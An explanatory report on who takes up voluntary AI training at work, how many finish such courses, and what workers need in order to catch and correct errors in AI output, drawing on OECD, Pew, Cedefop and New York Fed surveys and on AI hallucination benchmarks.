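# Who learns from voluntary AI training at work, and who ends up able to check AI output

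## What is voluntary AI training, and what does checking AI output require?

Voluntary AI training is job-related instruction in artificial intelligence that workers can decline without penalty. It is a form of voluntary upskilling, the general term for optional job training. Governments, AI companies and employers now offer much of it free, mostly as short online courses. The courses aim to help people get more out of AI tools. They are also relevant to the less visible work of checking AI output, which means noticing an AI tool's mistakes and correcting them before anyone acts on them.

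Suppose a purchasing assistant asks an AI system for a report on supplier costs. The report arrives within minutes, well written and well laid out, but it says a supplier raised its prices by 14% when the actual increase was 4%. A few weeks earlier, the employer had emailed all staff a link to an optional online course about AI. Whether the assistant's manager ends up using the wrong figure in negotiations depends partly on whether the assistant took the course and what it taught, but also on things no course can provide, such as a free half-hour before the deadline to check the report.

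### What is on offer

The course behind that link is probably self-paced, so the assistant would take it alone and online, with no tutor or timetable. It may also be a massive open online course (MOOC), which anyone can join, usually for free. Providers generally promise that such courses teach AI literacy, which means knowing what AI systems do, how they fail and how to use them. Researchers measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves or by testing them. The two methods can give different results for the same person, so it matters which one a study used.

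OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers free self-paced courses through its OpenAI Academy to anyone with a ChatGPT account. The entry course, AI Foundations, takes 60 to 75 minutes by OpenAI's estimate and covers AI basics, writing prompts (the instructions a user types), adding context, reviewing output and responsible use. Two further courses teach people to build repeatable workflows and to delegate tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own. The three courses together take about four hours. The British government runs a comparable programme called AI Skills Boost.

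In *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, Simo (2025), OpenAI's head of applications, committed the company to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. Simo conceded that upskilling programmes "have a mixed record" and have not always led to better jobs or higher wages, but argued that OpenAI's would do better because employers such as Walmart would help define the skills it taught. Nayak (2026), the company's head of certifications, repeated the target to a US House committee in *Testimony of Chaya Nayak*.

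Progress towards certifying Americans is hard to measure. In September 2026, OpenAI reported more than 4 million people "engaging with" Academy content (*OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program*, 2026), up from the 2.5 million Nayak reported in January 2026 and the 2 million Simo reported in September 2025. Engaging with content requires little, and the Academy is open worldwide, so the 4 million figure doesn't show how many Americans have been certified. The 300,000 badges that Haranas (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* don't show this either, because they belong to a global network of firms that build and sell services around OpenAI's products.

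The meaning of "certify" has also changed. In an October 2025 workforce policy paper, OpenAI (2025) described the aim more loosely as helping 10 million Americans "improve their AI skills". Two months later, when it announced its first certification courses, OpenAI (2025) promised a certification to people who completed AI Foundations, and a fuller credential to those who went on to more courses and a hands-on project. The Academy now has a course of the same name, but OpenAI specifies that the badge its graduates receive is not a certification and does not guarantee eligibility for one. Learners can earn OpenAI's other credentials through a ChatGPT app, which is open only to invited business and education customers. Readers cannot work out from any of these figures how many of the 10 million OpenAI has certified so far.

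It is also not always clear whether training is voluntary. OpenAI (2026) suggests using its courses for employee onboarding, among other uses. A new hire who finds a course on the first-week checklist will probably not feel free to skip it, even if it is formally optional.

### Using AI and overseeing it

Oversight skill, the ability to find an error in AI output and get it corrected, is different from skill at using AI. An office assistant who writes a precise prompt, attaches the right spreadsheets and gets a usable report at the first attempt is good at using AI, but may have very little oversight skill.

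OpenAI's courses address both. AI Foundations covers output review, and the course on agents asks learners to identify where a workflow needs human judgment. To earn a badge, a learner must complete the course and score at least 80% on a test of 10 to 20 questions drawn from a bank of 50. Anyone who fails gets a new selection of questions on the next attempt. A test of that length can show that someone knows AI output needs review, but it is much weaker evidence that the same person would stop to check the 14%. Trials in which researchers plant errors in AI output and count how many people catch them test this more directly.

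To get the figure corrected, the assistant has to suspect that it's wrong, be able to verify it, have time to do so, and have the authority to stop or correct the report. These four requirements come from reasoning about how office work goes. No trial has established that the list is complete, but research on how people rely on AI supports several of them.

Checking AI output starts with suspicion, because a worker who sees nothing odd has no reason to check. A lack of suspicion shows up as overreliance, which here means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition that also includes giving the system a task it should not be given. Under either definition, overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind, so a worker can distrust an AI system and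 still pass its errors along because checking takes effort and time is short.

Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than it deserves, is one of the causes that researchers propose for overreliance. Language models add to this bias because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, they present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident prose as everything else. The wording around the 14% therefore gives the assistant no sign that the figure is false. The opposite failure, underreliance, wastes time. Someone who doubted every number in the report would catch the false one but spend the afternoon checking the true ones. Knowing which numbers to doubt probably requires knowledge of the subject (a buyer who has dealt with that supplier for years may find 14% absurd) as well as of how AI systems fail.

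Then the assistant needs a way to verify the figure, which might be access to the supplier's invoices or enough arithmetic to recompute a percentage. Verifying computer code or a legal argument can take years of training. But people who can verify output don't always do it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had made up. Looking up a citation is routine work for a lawyer, so they probably either didn't suspect a problem or lacked the time to check.

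Checking AI output takes time as well as skill, and the time available depends on the job rather than the person. People with limited time and attention tend to accept the model's answer without proper verification, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this can happen to skilled professionals too. If an AI system saves a worker an hour but a careful check takes forty minutes, the net saving is only twenty minutes. A manager who plans on saving the full hour leaves no time for the check.

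The last requirement is the authority to correct errors. The assistant may find the true figure but be unable to get the report corrected, because it is already in a shared system that only the finance team can edit or because the manager regards the AI tool as more reliable than junior staff. An organisation that treats an AI system as authoritative can also undermine the earlier requirements because, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, this signals to staff that oversight is unnecessary or impossible.

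Correcting an error requires all four, so a weakness in any one limits how many errors get corrected. To use invented numbers, suppose each part holds 80% of the time, given that the ones before it held. The error then gets corrected in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A course that made workers suspect every error, and changed nothing else, would raise that to 51%. Training can plausibly improve suspicion and some kinds of verification, but time and authority come from whoever designs the job.

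### Why checking still matters in late 2026

Although AI models have improved a great deal, their output still needs checking. They give wrong answers when they could have declined to answer, and some models do this far more often than others.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures this with a test of factual recall in fields including business, law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to answer. A model that never refused or gave a partial answer would therefore score 100%, even if it got only a few questions wrong, while a model that refused every question it would otherwise have got wrong would score zero.

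*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. On a previous version of the test, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but it has risen again with the newest model.

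The 59% rate counts only the questions the model failed to get right, so the share of wrong answers overall is far smaller. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. That implies about 12 wrong answers in every 100 questions, which is still more than half of the questions it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, with 58% accuracy, gives about 5 wrong answers in 100. The more accurate model therefore gives more wrong answers, and a worker comparing the two on accuracy alone would not see that.

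These numbers may not fully apply to the purchasing assistant's work. The 3,000 questions are hard because the firm removed those that most models had mastered, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the test as one that models take without tools. A purchasing assistant whose AI system can search the web or read the invoices should see fewer invented facts. Still, the figures suggest that a fluent answer from a leading model can be a guess.

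The output has also grown longer. Artificial Analysis now tests agents on whole pieces of office work that produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos, and rates the quality of the analysis separately from the presentation. It found that Gemini 4 Carbon gained 293 points over Gemini 4 Argon on presentation but only 120 on analysis, on a scale built from head-to-head comparisons, while GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in analysis but got slightly worse in presentation. Good presentation is therefore poor evidence of good analysis. The firm's legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains even one material fabrication, even if it meets every grading criterion. The report with the 14% in it could fail under that rule.

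AI answers can leave out important facts, and a worker can catch the omission only by knowing what the answer should include. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to answers that omit key facts more often.

### From the offer to the caught error

For voluntary training to help a worker catch the false figure, someone must offer the course, and the worker must sign up, finish it, learn something from it, and have the time and authority to use that skill at work. A gap between two groups of workers can open or close at any of these five steps.

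The numbers below are invented to show how this can happen. An employer offers the same course to 1,000 office staff and 1,000 warehouse staff.

| Step | Office staff | Warehouse staff |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the course | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Signed up | 400 | 200 |
| Finished | 200 | 100 |
| Learned to catch errors | 150 | 90 |
| Able to use the skill at work | 100 | 30 |

In this example, office and warehouse staff are offered the course equally, but office staff sign up at twice the rate. Half of each group drops out, so the gap is still two to one among those who finish. It narrows among those who learn the skill, because the warehouse finishers have more to gain and nine in ten of them learn it, compared with three in four office finishers. It then widens to more than three to one, because few warehouse jobs come with the time to check an AI system's output or the standing to overrule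 it. An employer who looked only at how much the finishers learned would conclude that the course was helping warehouse staff most, while one who looked only at the bottom row might blame the course for a gap caused mostly by sign-up and job design.

The least prepared workers are the most likely to drop out of this chain. Researchers identify them by little formal education, low scores on tests of literacy or problem-solving, or little experience with digital tools, and the groups these measures identify only partly overlap. OpenAI's Nayak warned the House committee that people who already have spare time, skills and money could end up with most of AI's benefits, and presented free training as part of the remedy. Whether that works depends on who gets through all five steps, and OpenAI's published numbers mostly concern the early ones. The 4 million people who have engaged with the Academy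 have gone beyond the offer of training, but that figure doesn't show how far. A badge shows that its holder finished a course and is some evidence of learning. To learn anything about the last step, an evaluator would have to go into the workplace and see what happens to the 14%.

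## Who signs up for training, and why do others stay away?

People who take up job training tend to have more education, stronger reading skills and better-paid jobs than people who don't. This was true long before AI courses existed, and the evidence for it is far better than the evidence on those courses. This section therefore covers job training in general first, then whether the pattern changes when a course is free or about AI.

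### Job training in general

The best international evidence comes from the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, run in 31 countries and economies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Participants reported their recent training and took tests of literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, so researchers can compare training rates by measured skill as well as by qualifications. The table draws on the OECD's *Who is missing out?* and gives average rates of job-related learning over the previous 12 months among people aged 25 to 65.

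| Less likely to train | Rate | More likely to train | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest literacy (Level 1 or below) | 23% | Highest literacy (Level 4 or above) | 61% |
| Lowest-paid quarter of workers | 34% | Highest-paid quarter of workers | 58% |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 26% | Aged 25 to 34 | 51% |
| Neither parent finished upper secondary school | 28% | At least one parent has a tertiary qualification | 52% |

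Training rates differ about as much by a person's own education as by literacy. Adults with a tertiary qualification (a university degree or similar) have a training rate 35 percentage points higher than adults who never finished upper secondary school, and 19 points higher than those who finished it but went no further. In every participating country, graduates train the most and the least educated train the least. Men and women train at the same rate on average. The age gap is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the OECD could not exclude younger adults who were still finishing their first studies.

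Adults at literacy Level 1 can find information on a page and understand short texts, but they struggle with longer texts that contain distracting information. An AI-written report with one wrong figure is such a text. These adults would probably find it hardest to check the report, and they are also among the least likely to take training.

Even among graduates, 74% of those with the strongest problem-solving skills had taken part in education or training, compared with 42% of those with the weakest, according to the OECD's *To what extent do adults participate in education and training?*. These rates are higher than those in the table because they include learning unrelated to work. Some of the low scorers may be migrants who took the test in a second language, and their scores may be a poor measure of how well they solve problems. Even so, an employer who expected every graduate to sign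 up for a course would be wrong about a large minority of them.

The strongest predictor of training is a worker's job. Workers in skilled occupations train at a rate 34 points above workers in elementary ones, such as cleaners and kitchen assistants. When the OECD compared people of similar age, gender, family background, education and pay, a gap of 22 points remained. In the same comparison, the education gap shrank from 35 points to 14. This was a statistical adjustment, not an experiment, but it suggests that much of graduates' advantage comes from the jobs they hold. In 11 countries, even clerks and customer service staff train at a rate closer to that of elementary occupations than to that of skilled ones.

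These figures are an imperfect guide to what people choose freely, because most job training comes through an employer. In the OECD's *Why is participation not more common?*, 65% of people who took non-formal job-related training (courses that lead to no formal qualification) had at least some financial support from their employer, and 74% of the training took place in paid working hours. Some of it was surely compulsory. Health and safety is the most common subject, at 18% of such training, according to the OECD's *Trends in adult learning*, and 42% of the activities last a day or less. In Pew Research Center's *Job skills and training* (2024), 45% of American workers who had trained in the past year named an employer's requirement as a major reason. These surveys count a forklift driver on a mandatory safety day as a participant, just like an accountant who spends her evenings learning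 to program.

The gap for purely voluntary courses could therefore be smaller than the OECD's figure, because workers whose employers offer no training can still join a free public course. It could also be larger, because nobody sends workers on these courses. A warehouse worker who attends a safety day because a supervisor put it on the rota might never sign up for anything unprompted.

The education gap has narrowed by 8 points since the survey's first round (2012 in most countries), mainly because graduates now train less. In England it widened by 7 points. The gender gap closed because men's participation fell more than women's. The OECD changed how it measured non-formal learning between the two rounds, so small changes should be treated with caution.

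The figures are more encouraging in Norway, where 57% of the lowest-paid quarter of workers train, almost the same as the OECD average for the highest-paid quarter. The gap between Norway's highest and lowest earners is only 8 points. A country can evidently train many of its workers without leaving low earners far behind, but the comparison doesn't establish which Norwegian policies or employers are responsible.

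### Free online courses

MOOCs require neither a fee nor an employer's permission, so early enthusiasts hoped they would open higher education to people it had left out. The clearest early evidence comes from *Democratizing education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015), a study of 68 courses offered between 2012 and 2014 by HarvardX and MITx, the online course programmes of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American, and the difference was larger among teenagers and young adults.

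Neighbourhood is only a rough measure of a person's wealth, since a cleaner who rents a room in a wealthy district would look wealthy in this data. The courses also came from two elite universities and are now more than a decade old. A one-hour introduction to ChatGPT might attract a broader public. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a free course with no entry requirements will attract people from all backgrounds equally.

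Elements of AI is a closer match for today's AI courses. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched this free introductory course in 2018. Its promoters advertise more than a million sign-ups and say that about 40% of participants are women. These figures aren't broken down by education, so they don't show whether the course reached people without degrees. OpenAI's published totals for its Academy have the same limitation.

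### Training in AI

At first sight, AI training looks more evenly spread in American data. In an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of workers said they had taken a class or had extra training in the past year. *Workers' exposure to AI* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports that 24% of those workers had training that covered the use of AI, and that any differences by education were very modest.

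The 24% is a share of only those people who had trained. Among all workers, about 12% had recent AI training (0.51 × 0.24). Two groups with equal shares among trainees can still have very different shares across the whole workforce if one group trains much more than the other.

Graduates could be more than three times as likely as people without an upper secondary qualification to learn about AI through training, even if the same share of trainees in both groups covered it. The OECD's *How learning evolves across the life course* puts participation in adult learning at 61% for graduates and 19% for the less educated group. If 24% of trainees at every level of education covered AI, then out of 1,000 graduates, 610 would train and about 146 would learn about AI. Out of 1,000 people in the less educated group, 190 would train and about 46 would learn about AI.

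The American ratio may be quite different, because the 61% and 19% are international averages that include people without jobs. The OECD places the United States among the countries with the widest education gaps, at 45 points or more. But a 2016 Pew Research Center survey found a much smaller gap, with 56% of working graduates and 45% of all workers having trained in the past year. If 24% of those who trained in each group had covered AI, the shares would be 13% and 11%. The OECD and Pew gaps differ partly because of the groups compared, since "all workers" includes the graduates themselves, and Americans who never finished high school are a small minority of the workforce. Lin and Parker's finding is compatible with either a wide or a narrow gap.

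European data point more clearly to a gap. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, surveyed 5,342 workers in 11 EU countries between February and May 2024. Only 15% had taken part in training on AI tools in the past year, although 61% thought they would probably need new knowledge and skills to cope with AI's effects on their work (Cedefop, 2024). Pouliakas and Becuwe (2024), in *AI and the EU skilling challenge*, found low AI use and little AI training in lower-skilled jobs, and more AI training in organisations where staff have formal representation. Cedefop also described older workers and women as less well served, although women take part in job training overall as often as men do. With only about 500 respondents in each country, the survey describes Europe as a whole better than any one country.

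A more recent American survey is less clear. Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that works on education and employment, polled 3,020 people aged 16 and over in late November and early December 2025. In its report, *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), 31% of people without a four-year degree report having had AI training at work, compared with 37% overall. The 37% includes people without degrees, so the rate for graduates must be higher. If we assume that six in ten respondents lacked a degree, the rate for graduates would be 46%, and the gap between the two groups would be 15 points rather than 6.

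The survey also reports separate rates for men and women without degrees, 42% and 34%, which can't both be right if the combined figure is 31%. An even mix of the two would give 38%, slightly above the overall rate, and the education gap would disappear. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the survey is weak evidence for a gap in either direction.

Estimates of how common AI training is also vary widely, mostly because researchers ask different people different questions. In November 2025, only 15.9% of American workers in a New York Fed survey said their employer offered AI training, while at about the same time 37% of Jobs for the Future's respondents reported AI training at work. The OECD's *AI and skills* puts the share with employer-funded training at more than half, but only among workers who already use AI, and the figure comes from research published in 2023. A heading in an OECD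 presentation states that AI training "does not reach those most in need", but the chart below it shows participation in adult learning of every kind. The claim may well be true, but the chart supports it only by analogy with adult learning in general.

None of these surveys separates AI courses that workers chose from those their employers assigned, so the evidence that voluntary AI training attracts better-prepared workers is mostly indirect. It comes from the long record of job training, the early MOOCs and the European results.

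### Why people stay away

About half of adults in the OECD's 2023 survey had neither taken nor wanted non-formal job-related training in the past year. Another 11% had wanted training but took none, and 13% had trained but wanted more. Only these last two groups, about a quarter of adults, reported what had stopped them.

Graduates report obstacles to training twice as often as people who didn't finish upper secondary school (30% against 15%), even though they train far more. This is because a person has to want training before anything can get in the way of it. The OECD points out that the least educated are half as likely as graduates to report an obstacle but only a third as likely to train. Relative to how much training each group gets, obstacles are therefore about one and a half times as common among the least educated. Someone who read only the raw percentages might conclude that graduates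 need the most help.

Many workers are never offered training. In Cedefop's survey, 44% thought their organisation was unlikely to provide training to deal with AI. Employer support seems to matter a great deal. Countries where the share of trainees with employer funding is 10 points higher tend to have an overall training rate about 7 points higher, though this is a correlation and countries differ in many other ways. Training offers are even rarer outside formal employment. According to Digital Watch's *ILO warns lifelong learning is critical for the future AI economy*, the UN's International Labour Organization found that only 16% of people aged 15 to 64 had taken part in structured training in the past year, while employer-supported training reached 51% of full-time employees in formal companies.

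Workers whose employers offer no training can take a free public course only if they hear about it. In the Jobs for the Future survey, 31% of respondents looked to social media for information about AI, 27% to news articles and 9% to their employer. Workers who follow technology closely will probably come across a free course on social media or in the news, but others may never learn that it exists.

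Lack of time is the obstacle that people name most often. In the OECD survey, 48% of adults who had missed out on training they wanted said the main reason was lack of time because of work or family duties. Among American workers who said they needed more training but hadn't had any, 43% told the Pew Research Center that they couldn't find the time. Self-paced courses help with awkward timetables, but they still take time. Most job training happens in paid hours, whereas a worker who takes an optional course at home gives up part of an evening. OpenAI's introductory course takes little more than an hour, but that hour is harder to find for someone who works two jobs and looks after children than for a salaried analyst. Women are more likely than men to report an obstacle (27% against 20%), although they train just as often.

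The share of people who cite cost varies more with income. In the same group of American workers, about four in ten with lower or middle incomes said they couldn't afford training, compared with 11% with upper incomes. Although free AI courses exist, 33% of respondents to a Jobs for the Future survey named the high cost of courses and tools as an obstacle to learning more about AI. Some may not know about the free courses, and others may be thinking of subscriptions to the AI systems themselves. A further 30% had trouble finding reliable sources of information, which is understandable when companies with a product to sell provide so much of it.

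A self-paced course may also be the wrong format. Of the American workers who wanted more training, only 13% told Pew that classes or online tutorials would be the best way to get it, while 28% preferred to learn on the job. Workers with no more than a high school diploma were more likely than others not to know what would suit them. With AI in particular, people seem happy to teach themselves. Among respondents to a Jobs for the Future survey who wanted to know more about AI, 62% planned to experiment on their own and 53% planned to watch YouTube tutorials or take informal courses. Experimenting can teach people a lot about what an AI system does, but it's less likely to reveal errors they haven't noticed.

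Low confidence is harder to measure. Researchers distinguish situational barriers, such as family duties, from dispositional ones, which come from a person's outlook and earlier experience of learning. The website Education Progress traces this classification to Cross (1981). People with weaker skills may doubt that they can learn something new, and the OECD cites earlier research that treats belief in one's own ability as a key reason for taking part in learning. A person who did badly at school and expects to do badly on a course may tell an interviewer that they aren't interested. Some of the half of adults who apparently want no training may therefore be avoiding another failure. This is plausible, but the participation figures can't show how many people it describes.

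Finally, many people see no use for AI in their jobs. Among American workers who used AI little or not at all in October 2024, only 22% of those without a bachelor's degree thought AI could do at least some of their work, compared with 44% of those with one. These answers partly reflect real differences between jobs, since an AI system that drafts letters is no use to someone unloading a lorry. But the survey predates AI systems that can take on whole pieces of office work. Among the non-users, 21% had not heard of AI being used in the workplace at all, so they are unlikely to have considered a course on it.

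Workplaces can make these obstacles larger or smaller. EPR's *First findings from European Training and Learning Survey describe enabling conditions* summarises a European survey that Cedefop published in April 2026. Workers took part in employer-organised learning more often when it led to career progression and when their workload was manageable. Learning that workers started themselves was more common where colleagues shared information. Emailing all staff a link to training does not change any of these conditions.

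### What workers would pay for AI training

The simplest explanation for unequal sign-up is that less educated workers aren't interested. The most direct test comes from questions about AI that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York added to its November 2025 Survey of Consumer Expectations, which is representative of the US population. The bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, published the results in *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training* (2026).

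AI use varied widely by education, pay and working hours. In the past year, 39% of workers had used AI tools in their current job, but the rate was 58.7% among college graduates and 22.9% among everyone else. It rose from 15.9% among workers earning under $50,000 to 66.3% among those earning over $200,000. Full-time workers used AI more than part-time workers (42.7% against 24.7%). Access was part of the reason, since 37% of all workers said their workplace didn't offer AI tools and another 11% said their employer prohibited them.

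About two thirds of the users thought AI made them more productive. Around 40% finished tasks faster and 22% completed more tasks, but 19% said that tasks took longer because they were still learning, so training has an obvious purpose for them.

Across all workers, 38% considered AI training important to them, but only 15.9% had an employer that offered any. Among those who valued training, 68% expected it to make their job easier, 56.7% expected to become more productive, and 39.2% thought few future jobs would be done without AI. Among the roughly 60% who didn't consider it important, the most common reason was that they didn't expect to use AI in their jobs (48.5%). A further 21.1% didn't think AI would change their industry, and 19.6% thought that using AI tools at work required no training or that training wouldn't help.

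The economists then asked workers whose employers offered no AI training what share of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job with extensive AI training. The average answer was 11.4%, but about 61% of these workers would give up nothing. Another 20% would give up a tenth of their pay or less, and 19% would give up more.

Conversely, workers who already had access to training were asked how much extra pay they would need to take an identical job without it. They asked for 24.2% on average, with a median of 15%. About a quarter wanted no extra pay, and 53% wanted more than 10%. Loss aversion, the tendency to demand more for giving something up than one would pay to get it, could explain the gap between this average and the one for workers without access. Selection is another possible explanation, because employers may offer training mainly in jobs where AI is useful,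 and people who value training may seek out those employers. The workers with access had not necessarily taken any training.

Workers were willing to give up a significantly larger share of their salary for access if they had no college degree, were younger, were non-white or had been in their job for less than a year. Among workers who already had access, those without a degree also wanted a significantly larger raise to give it up. Yet people without degrees used AI least and were among the least likely to have an employer that offered training. Because they valued access more than graduates did, a lack of interest probably doesn't explain the gap.

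These numbers may overstate what people would pay for training. Nobody in the survey took a pay cut, and people often name larger sums in hypothetical questions than they would pay in practice. For someone earning $50,000, 11.4% is $5,700 a year, which is a lot when OpenAI's courses are free. Respondents may have been valuing an employer that invests in its staff, or a job that seemed likely to last, as much as the lessons.

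The answers were also given as shares of salary, so a larger share need not mean more money. A worker on $40,000 who would give up 12% would lose $4,800, while one on $90,000 who would give up 8% would lose $7,200. The share is arguably the better measure of sacrifice, since $4,800 is harder to spare on the lower salary than $7,200 is on the higher one. And because the average depends on a minority of enthusiasts, a group can have a high average even if most members would pay nothing. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers without degrees, as a group, don't care about AI training, since some of them appear to want it a great deal.

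### When declining makes sense

Some of the people who stay away may have made a sound decision. A care worker, for example, might gain more from spending the time on a course on moving patients safely. In Pew's 2024 survey, 35% of the workers who had not trained in the past year said they hadn't felt the need. The people who answered zero in the New York Fed survey may have been equally sensible. A roofer who expects to keep roofing has little reason to accept lower pay for lessons in writing prompts, and an employer who aimed for a 100% sign-up rate would waste that roofer's time.

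On this view, unequal sign-up is partly a good sign, because the people who join are the ones with a use for the skill. This fits the finding that occupation predicts training better than education or pay, and the most common reason workers gave the New York Fed for not valuing AI training. It doesn't fit the workers without degrees who would pay for access and can't get it, or the four in ten low earners who wanted training and couldn't afford it.

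Workers' judgments about whether they need training can also go out of date. A worker who correctly decided in 2024 that AI had nothing to do with her job may find that her employer has since bought a system that writes her schedules and summarises customer complaints. The OECD argues that most workers need only a general understanding of AI, but its definition of AI literacy includes being able to evaluate AI systems critically while using them. That is easier than learning to build such systems, and it is relevant to many more jobs.

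Surveys can't show how many of the people who decline training are right to do so, because nobody observes what they would have gained. The New York Fed's respondents explained their lack of interest by whether they expected to use AI in their jobs, but people who don't use AI may still need to check its output. A warehouse worker might reasonably say she doesn't expect to use AI, yet spend her shift following a picking list that an AI system produced. She would be the person best placed to notice if the list sent her to the wrong shelf.

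## How many people finish, and what does a completion figure count?

Most people who sign up for a free online course don't finish it, but published completion rates range from about 2% to more than half. Much of that spread comes from different ways of counting. A completion rate is the share of a starting group that finishes. The group can be everyone who registered, everyone who opened the course or everyone who took the first test. Finishing can mean passing an exam or clicking on the last page.

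### Harvard and MIT's free courses

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analyses every course that HarvardX and MITx ran on the edX platform from 2012 to May 2018. The 261 courses, many of which ran more than once, drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. About half of the registrants (52%) never opened the course material, and the paper calculates completion only among those who did. To complete a course, a learner needed a passing grade.

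| Year | Everyone who opened a course | Those who said they meant to finish | Those who paid for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

The completion rate was even lower among all registrations, at 1.8% in 2017–18 (30,650 of about 1.72 million).

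The overall completion rate fell because the rate among learners who hadn't paid dropped from 4.7% in 2013–14 to 1.0% in 2017–18. Payers finished at much the same rate in both years. In 2013–14 there were about as many certificates as completions, so free learners who passed could evidently expect one. By 2017–18 there were only about as many certificates as paying finishers, which suggests that free learners no longer got certificates and so had little reason to take the tests. The fall in their completion rate is therefore weak evidence that they were learning less.

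The share of people who registered for another course the following year fell steeply, from 38% of those who first registered in 2012–13 to 7% (in the article's text) or 10% (in its data table) of those who first registered in 2016–17. A low return rate probably matters more for AI than for ancient history, because a lesson on how AI systems fail can go out of date within a year.

The study is useful for judging how much the choice of starting group matters. It is a poor guide to how many people will finish a short AI course today, because a short course requires far less of them than a university course with graded tests.

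### One AI course, several completion rates

The German software company SAP offers a three-week introduction to AI for a general audience on its free course platform, openSAP. The course has about three hours of video and comes in German and English versions. In *Exploring the World of AI*, Hügle, Michaeli and Seegerer, who worked on the course, report that the German version lost only 3.3% of its learners, compared with 48% to 86% in other MOOCs. Yet only about a quarter of the people who enrolled earned the full certificate, the Record of Achievement, which required more than half of the exam points.

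| | German version | English version |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 2,064 | 8,902 |
| Used the course material | 70% of those enrolled (about 1,440) | 54% of those enrolled (about 4,810) |
| Earned the full record | 35.4% of those who used it (about 510) | 35.0% of those who used it (about 1,680) |
| Earned the full record, as a share of everyone enrolled | 25% | 19% |
| Lost between the first test and the last | 3.3% | 18.8% |

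All these figures can be true because the 3.3% covers only people who took the weekly tests. It excludes people who enrolled and never came back, and people who watched most of the videos but skipped the tests. The people most likely to leave had mostly done so before the first test.

The 3.3% is also a net figure, because each person who came back offsets one who had left. About 12% of the German test-takers had left by the second week, and a few more left after that, but some returned for the final exam. Out of every 100 people who took the first test, about 88 took the second and about 97 took the last.

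openSAP gave a Confirmation of Participation to people who opened more than half of the material without earning the full record. They made up 37.6% of those who used the German material. If people with this confirmation counted as finishers, the German completion rate would be 51% of everyone enrolled, and the English rate would be 30%.

The course also had advantages that an emailed link lacks. It released a new chapter each week and had a discussion forum, and three quarters of the people who enrolled in the German version already had an openSAP account. When the timetabled run ended, openSAP left the material online as a self-paced course. Newcomers could no longer take the exams or earn the full record, so Hügle and colleagues have no information about how they did. Self-paced learners were more likely to open the material than those in the timetabled run (79% in German and 74% in English),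 perhaps because they could start as soon as they enrolled.

### Credit, free subscriptions and orders

Completion tends to be higher when people get something for finishing. Hügle and colleagues cite a 19% completion rate among people who could get university credit for Elements of AI, a Finnish introductory course. They think the rate without credit is far lower, and give about 6.5% as typical for MOOCs. The million sign-ups that Elements of AI advertises would mean 190,000 finishers at 19% and 65,000 at 6.5%.

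The offer of university credit probably explains only part of the 19%. People who want credit are often students, who are used to passing exams and have time set aside for study. Separating the effect of the offer from the effect of who it attracts would take a trial that offered credit to some learners at random.

Malta has tried a different reward, a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot for people who finish AI for Everyone. The government launched this free online programme in May 2026, and its three courses take about two hours in total. According to BusinessNow.mt's *15,839 complete ‘AI for Everyone’ programme since its launch*, more than 29,000 people started in the first seven weeks and 15,839 finished, about 54%. The final rate for this group may be higher, since some had only just begun. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba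 informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* gives a later count of about 32,000 finishers, but calculating a rate would require a count of starters from the same date.

The Maltese completion rate of 54% is many times higher than any rate in the Harvard and MIT data for people who hadn't paid. The programme's length and reward probably helped, and the figure is also higher because it leaves out people who registered but never began. Some people will have clicked through the lessons to get the subscription. The minister responsible said that anyone who completes the courses and answers the related questions will understand AI well enough to use it safely. A count of finishers can't confirm that, because it doesn't measure what they learned.

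Making a course mandatory doesn't guarantee quick completion either. The United Arab Emirates required more than 54,000 federal public servants to take an online AI course. The course's provider reports in Apolitical's *How the UAE government made AI training mandatory* that 50.5% of those enrolled had finished two months after the launch. That is slightly below Malta's rate for a voluntary course that came with a gift, but the two populations have little in common, so the comparison can't show whether gifts work better than mandates.

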